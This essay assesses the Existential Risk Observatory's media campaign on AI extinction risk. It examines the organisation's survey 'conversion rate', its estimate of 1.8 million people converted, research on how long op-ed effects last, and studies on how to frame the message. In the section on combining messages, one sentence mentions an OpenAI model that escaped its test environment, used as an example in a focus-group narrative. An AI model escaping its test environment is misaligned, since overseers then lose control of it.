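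People's own experience with AI may also have raised awareness. At least 80% of participants in each of the April 2023 surveys knew of ChatGPT, but the organisation did not report whether they had used it. According to YouGov, 63% of Americans who often used AI tools in April 2023 were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using a chatbot may make the danger seem more real. However, frequent users also tend to follow technology news, so this comparison, like the trend, cannot separate the effect of using AI from the effect of media coverage.

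The Dutch figures also do not show an effect of the Observatory's own work. In the first study, about 11% of Dutch participants named AI beforehand, compared with 7% of Americans, and the Observatory had already been placing articles in Dutch newspapers for more than a year. But the study used three Dutch items, so it probably had only 150 Dutch participants, and a four-point gap between samples of these sizes could easily arise by chance. The two countries also differ in many other ways.

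YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). AI progress sped up for both groups alike, so something else must have shaped their responses, such as the outlets they follow or the politicians they trust. A survey sample with too many liberals will therefore exaggerate the national rise. YouGov's figures imply an increase of 9 points in a sample with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, but 14 points in one with three liberals for every conservative.

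If the organisation asked the question every month, it could check whether awareness rises after weeks of heavy coverage and falls when the coverage stops. It could also ask participants which news they follow and how often they use AI, then compare the trend among people who follow a lot of news but rarely use AI with the trend among frequent AI users who follow little news.

Extinction made headlines in early September, just after the latest survey. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the coverage followed a public statement by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%. Axios pointed out that influential figures in AI had been saying similar things for years. Because the news was a statement about the danger rather than a new AI system or an accident, a survey soon afterwards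 would have come closer than any of the five so far to measuring the effect of coverage alone.

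## From survey results to a case for media work

The organisation used figures on opinion change to argue for media work before it had run any surveys of its own. When it set its targets for 2022, it cited research in which 15–20% of readers changed their opinion after reading an op-ed and about half of the changes lasted. If all 1.2 million claimed readers of the papers that ran its first two op-eds had read the pieces, those rates would have meant 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of opinion.

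The research was probably a randomised experiment reported in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). Yale University's summary, *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), has matching numbers. Among people who had read nothing, 50% agreed with the op-ed's author, compared with 65–70% of those who had just read the piece. The gap shrank by about half within ten days.

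In a November 2024 appeal for donations, Barten gave the organisation's own "conversion rate" of 34–50% for its articles, "of which about half remains over time". He estimated that $35,000 would pay for roughly two leading pieces and ten supporting ones, though he could not cleanly separate media work from the organisation's other work. At the time, the organisation had enough money for about five months.

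"Conversion rate" is a new and easily misread name for the Human Extinction Events indicator. Barten described it in the appeal as the share of readers who "newly connect AI to human extinction", but it also includes people who had already listed AI and only moved it up. In December 2022, this group could have been at most 7% of American participants. In a sample like that of August 2026, where 34% named AI unprompted, it could include all of that 34% except those who already ranked AI first.

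### Rebuilding the 1.8 million

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (12 September 2025), Abramovitch and Chen estimated how many minutes people spent watching each channel, weighted the minutes for the quality of the audience and the message, and divided by the cost. Good channels achieved roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. In a comment on the post ten days later, Barten reported 254 minutes per dollar for the Observatory's work overall, without any quality adjustment. He also reported an average lasting conversion rate of 22% and a total of about 1.8 million people converted.

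His measure, the conversion rate, has a clear advantage over viewing time because it at least records a change in readers' answers. Another commenter, lilly, compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

The total of 1.8 million, divided by 0.22, implies about 8.2 million readers. If half of the effect lasts, 44% of those readers must have changed their answers at first. Barten acknowledged that his estimates of views, mostly from circulation figures, "may be on the high side".

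Coppock and colleagues give a rough idea of how high. They started with a circulation of 2.1 million for *The New York Times*, took 95% as the share who read the opinion section, and guessed that at most a quarter of those read any one op-ed. That left about 507,000 readers, or 24% of circulation. For *USA Today*, they assumed that only half of readers look at the opinion pages, which gave 12.5%.

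The table applies a similar reduction to Barten's total and then adds other possible corrections one at a time. Only the first row uses his figures, and the others are illustrations, not estimates.

| Assumption added | Readers | Lasting conversion rate | People converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barten's figures | 8.2 million | 22% | 1.8 million |
| Only one in four of the people counted read the piece | 2.05 million | 22% | 450,000 |
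| 10 of the initial 44 points come from demand effects and repeated questions | 2.05 million | 17% | 350,000 |
| A further 4 points come from people who only moved AI up their list | 2.05 million | 15% | 310,000 |
| A quarter of the remaining effect lasts instead of half | 2.05 million | 7.5% | 150,000 |

Two further problems are harder to quantify. If the 1.8 million adds up the audiences of separate articles, a regular TIME reader is counted several times, although each person can make the connection between AI and extinction for the first time only once. Ordinary readers also pay less attention than survey participants. Barten assumed that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one, while the online participants in the op-ed experiment spent two to four minutes on each piece. Survey conversion rates are therefore likely to be too high for the public.

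Even at face value, 1.8 million people are only about 0.7% of American adults, and some of the organisation's readers are Dutch. Its articles could directly account for less than one of the 27 percentage points by which American awareness has risen since 2022. Coppock and colleagues similarly calculate that a successful op-ed, which reaches about 0.2% of American adults, moves national opinion by 0.02 percentage points if it changes the minds of a tenth of its readers.

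The articles may still have been good value. At Barten's reading times, 8.2 million readers would spend 7.8 to 16.8 million minutes on them. At 254 minutes per dollar, that implies total spending of about $31,000 to $66,000. The upper figure is close to what the four TIME pieces and roughly 20 other items mentioned in the funding appeal would cost at the appeal's own prices. Each lasting conversion would then cost 2 to 4 cents, or 20 to 43 cents with every reduction in the table applied. Coppock and colleagues consider 50 cents to $3 per changed mind reasonable, and they count changes immediately after reading, so a lasting change would cost about twice as much. A funder who doubts most of Barten's assumptions could still find the articles cheap, but whether they are worth buying depends more on what a conversion leads to.

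### Whether the change lasts

The organisation has never measured whether the effects of media coverage persist. The summary of its first study acknowledged this and relied on previous research for the claim that about half of such effects remain.

Coppock and colleagues did measure it, with a stronger design. They recruited 3,571 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to read one of five published op-eds or none. The op-eds all took libertarian positions, on funding for the Amtrak railway, climate change, a flat income tax, health care for veterans, and the benefits of Wall Street. Everyone then answered the same questions on all five issues, so the researchers could compare people who had read a given op-ed with those who had not.

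Each op-ed moved opinion on its own subject, by 0.43 points (climate) to 0.92 points (Wall Street) on a seven-point scale, and had little effect on the other subjects. About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and it had hardly shrunk further after 30 days, when 69% of the participants were still responding. The effects were smaller in a parallel experiment that used four of the op-eds with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals.

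To estimate how many people changed their minds, the researchers set a cutoff at the control group's median opinion and counted everyone on the op-ed author's side of it as agreeing. By this measure, the op-eds raised agreement by 20 percentage points among the Mechanical Turk participants and by 12 among the professionals. The researchers had not chosen the cutoff in advance, and moving it to the 25th percentile lowers the Mechanical Turk figure to 13 points.

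*Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* lists ten errors in the article, including slightly wrong sample sizes, an overstated significance level and misspelled names in the references. None of the corrections changes a conclusion.

The finding that half the effect lasts is therefore solid for these op-eds, but there are good reasons to doubt that it applies to the conversion rate. In the experiment, the difference between readers and a control group halved. The Observatory instead halves the full change between two sets of answers, which may include changes that the article did not cause and that might not fade at the same rate.

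The questions also differ. Someone asked a month later whether they favour a flat tax needs only an opinion, because the question names the subject, but someone asked for three causes of extinction has to think of AI unaided. Coppock and colleagues suggest that the immediate effect of an op-ed combines new information, which stays, with priming, which fades. Priming, where a subject comes to mind easily because a person has just encountered it, probably plays a larger part in the three-causes question, so more than half of the effect could disappear.

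On the other hand, the idea that AI could cause extinction was new to many readers in 2022 and 2023, and a new idea may stay with people longer than another argument about taxes. Later news about AI could also have reminded them of it. The organisation could find out by contacting its participants again after a month and asking only the three-causes question. If the same share responded as in the op-ed experiment, about 207 of 300 readers would answer, enough to tell whether the lasting share is nearer a half or a quarter.

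### From awareness to policy

In the funding appeal, Barten called low awareness a major reason risk-reducing regulation does not pass: "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" His example was SB-1047, a California AI safety bill. It doesn't fit the argument very well, because low awareness did not stop the state's legislature from passing the bill in 2024. The governor then vetoed it, and a more worried public might have made the veto politically harder.

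Barten has also wondered whether there is a tipping point, which he said research on other subjects places somewhere between 10% and 25% awareness. The latest survey put awareness in the United States at 34%, above that range. Whether a tipping point has been reached is hard to judge, because he did not specify whether he expected awareness to grow faster, a majority to demand regulation, or a law to pass. Awareness may also be the wrong measure, since someone who types "AI" into the second box of a survey form may never have mentioned it to anyone, and so may not bring others along as a campaigner can.

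A commenter under the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 post called the goal of raising awareness "just about accomplished". The post reported that people who are aware of AI existential risk often support far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause, as do some who are unaware of it.

The support among unaware people is a problem for the theory that awareness has to come first. In April 2023, before seeing any article or video, 22% of participants wanted a government moratorium, but only 12% named AI as a cause of extinction. At least 10 of the 22 percentage points must have come from people the organisation counted as unaware. They may have wanted a pause for other reasons, such as worries about jobs or misinformation.

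Believing in the danger also doesn't make people treat it as a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI would likely drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of voters expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. If believing that extinction is likely makes so little difference, adding AI to a list of three possible causes probably makes even less.

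### Extinction or everyday harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigners should not lead with extinction. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Warnings of extinction had been prominent for three years, yet searches for "AI extinction" remained rare and no mass movement had formed.

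They tested the idea on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with 18 short messages on six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it ranked worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

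This is useful evidence about which of several short messages people prefer. It doesn't show that an article about extinction fails to persuade, because the method only ranks messages against one another and each theme had just three messages. The researchers also didn't observe whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative. They acknowledge that they inferred the psychological explanations from research on other subjects.

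Their alternative also relies on an uncertain step. They hope that public anger over, for example, chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the anger could lead only to age limits for chatbots. The connection to the Observatory's proposed treaty is even weaker, because voters who want safer chatbots for their children have no obvious reason to ask for an international limit on AI training.

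The discussion of The Argument's poll suggests a different use for awareness. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, one of the participants, worried that only a crisis would make AI a leading political issue. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, compared the situation to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. If opinion on AI also has little political effect until an event occurs, people who already know the extinction argument may interpret that event differently from people who have never heard it. Such a difference would be a reason to keep publishing articles that have no visible political effect for years, though no survey has tested for it yet.

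Campaigners may be able to combine the two kinds of message. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions while listening. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a narrative in favour of safety guardrails worked with all four groups when it began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure how much opinion would shift nationally.

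A related objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. Headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about existential risk throughout. In one experiment participants rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but this did not recur in the next experiment.

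This finding helps the Observatory in two ways, because it also shows, with the control group its own studies lack, that coverage of extinction shifts beliefs. But the experiments tested individuals, and as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they leave open whether discussing extinction draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms.

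### Fear, support for regulation and distress

An experiment at the University of Oxford comes closest to testing whether reading an article leads people to support a policy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes the experiment, which Johanna ran for a master's dissertation. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions, and one moved from fear to hope.

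The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were not statistically significant. They were more likely to think that regulation would work, which may explain why the article raised support for an agency so much while frightening people less.

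This is better evidence than the Observatory's own that reading a single article can increase support for regulation, at least immediately afterwards. Johanna advises some caution, because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. Barten commented that because there was only one article for each emotional tone, the differences could have come from some other property of the articles.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Otto's summary, who was planning a similar project, objected to the conversion rate on ethical grounds, not wanting to measure success as "X% more people now have a new nightmare". Barten replied that some distress is unavoidable, that he had not heard of anyone suffering much from the organisation's work, and that people have a right to know. He said that learning about the risk had caused him stress too, but that he never regretted it because it led him to work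 he finds meaningful. He also knew nobody who regretted learning about climate change in the 1990s.

The argument from a right to know is strong and does not depend on survey results. Barten's personal evidence is weaker, since most readers of an op-ed cannot turn their worry into a career. Asking readers about distress immediately after reading and again a month later would show how common it is. If Johanna's results hold up, the organisation could also limit distress by writing more hopeful articles when it argues for regulation, with little loss of persuasive effect. The choice would be harder when it argues for a pause, because the frightening article worked best for that purpose.
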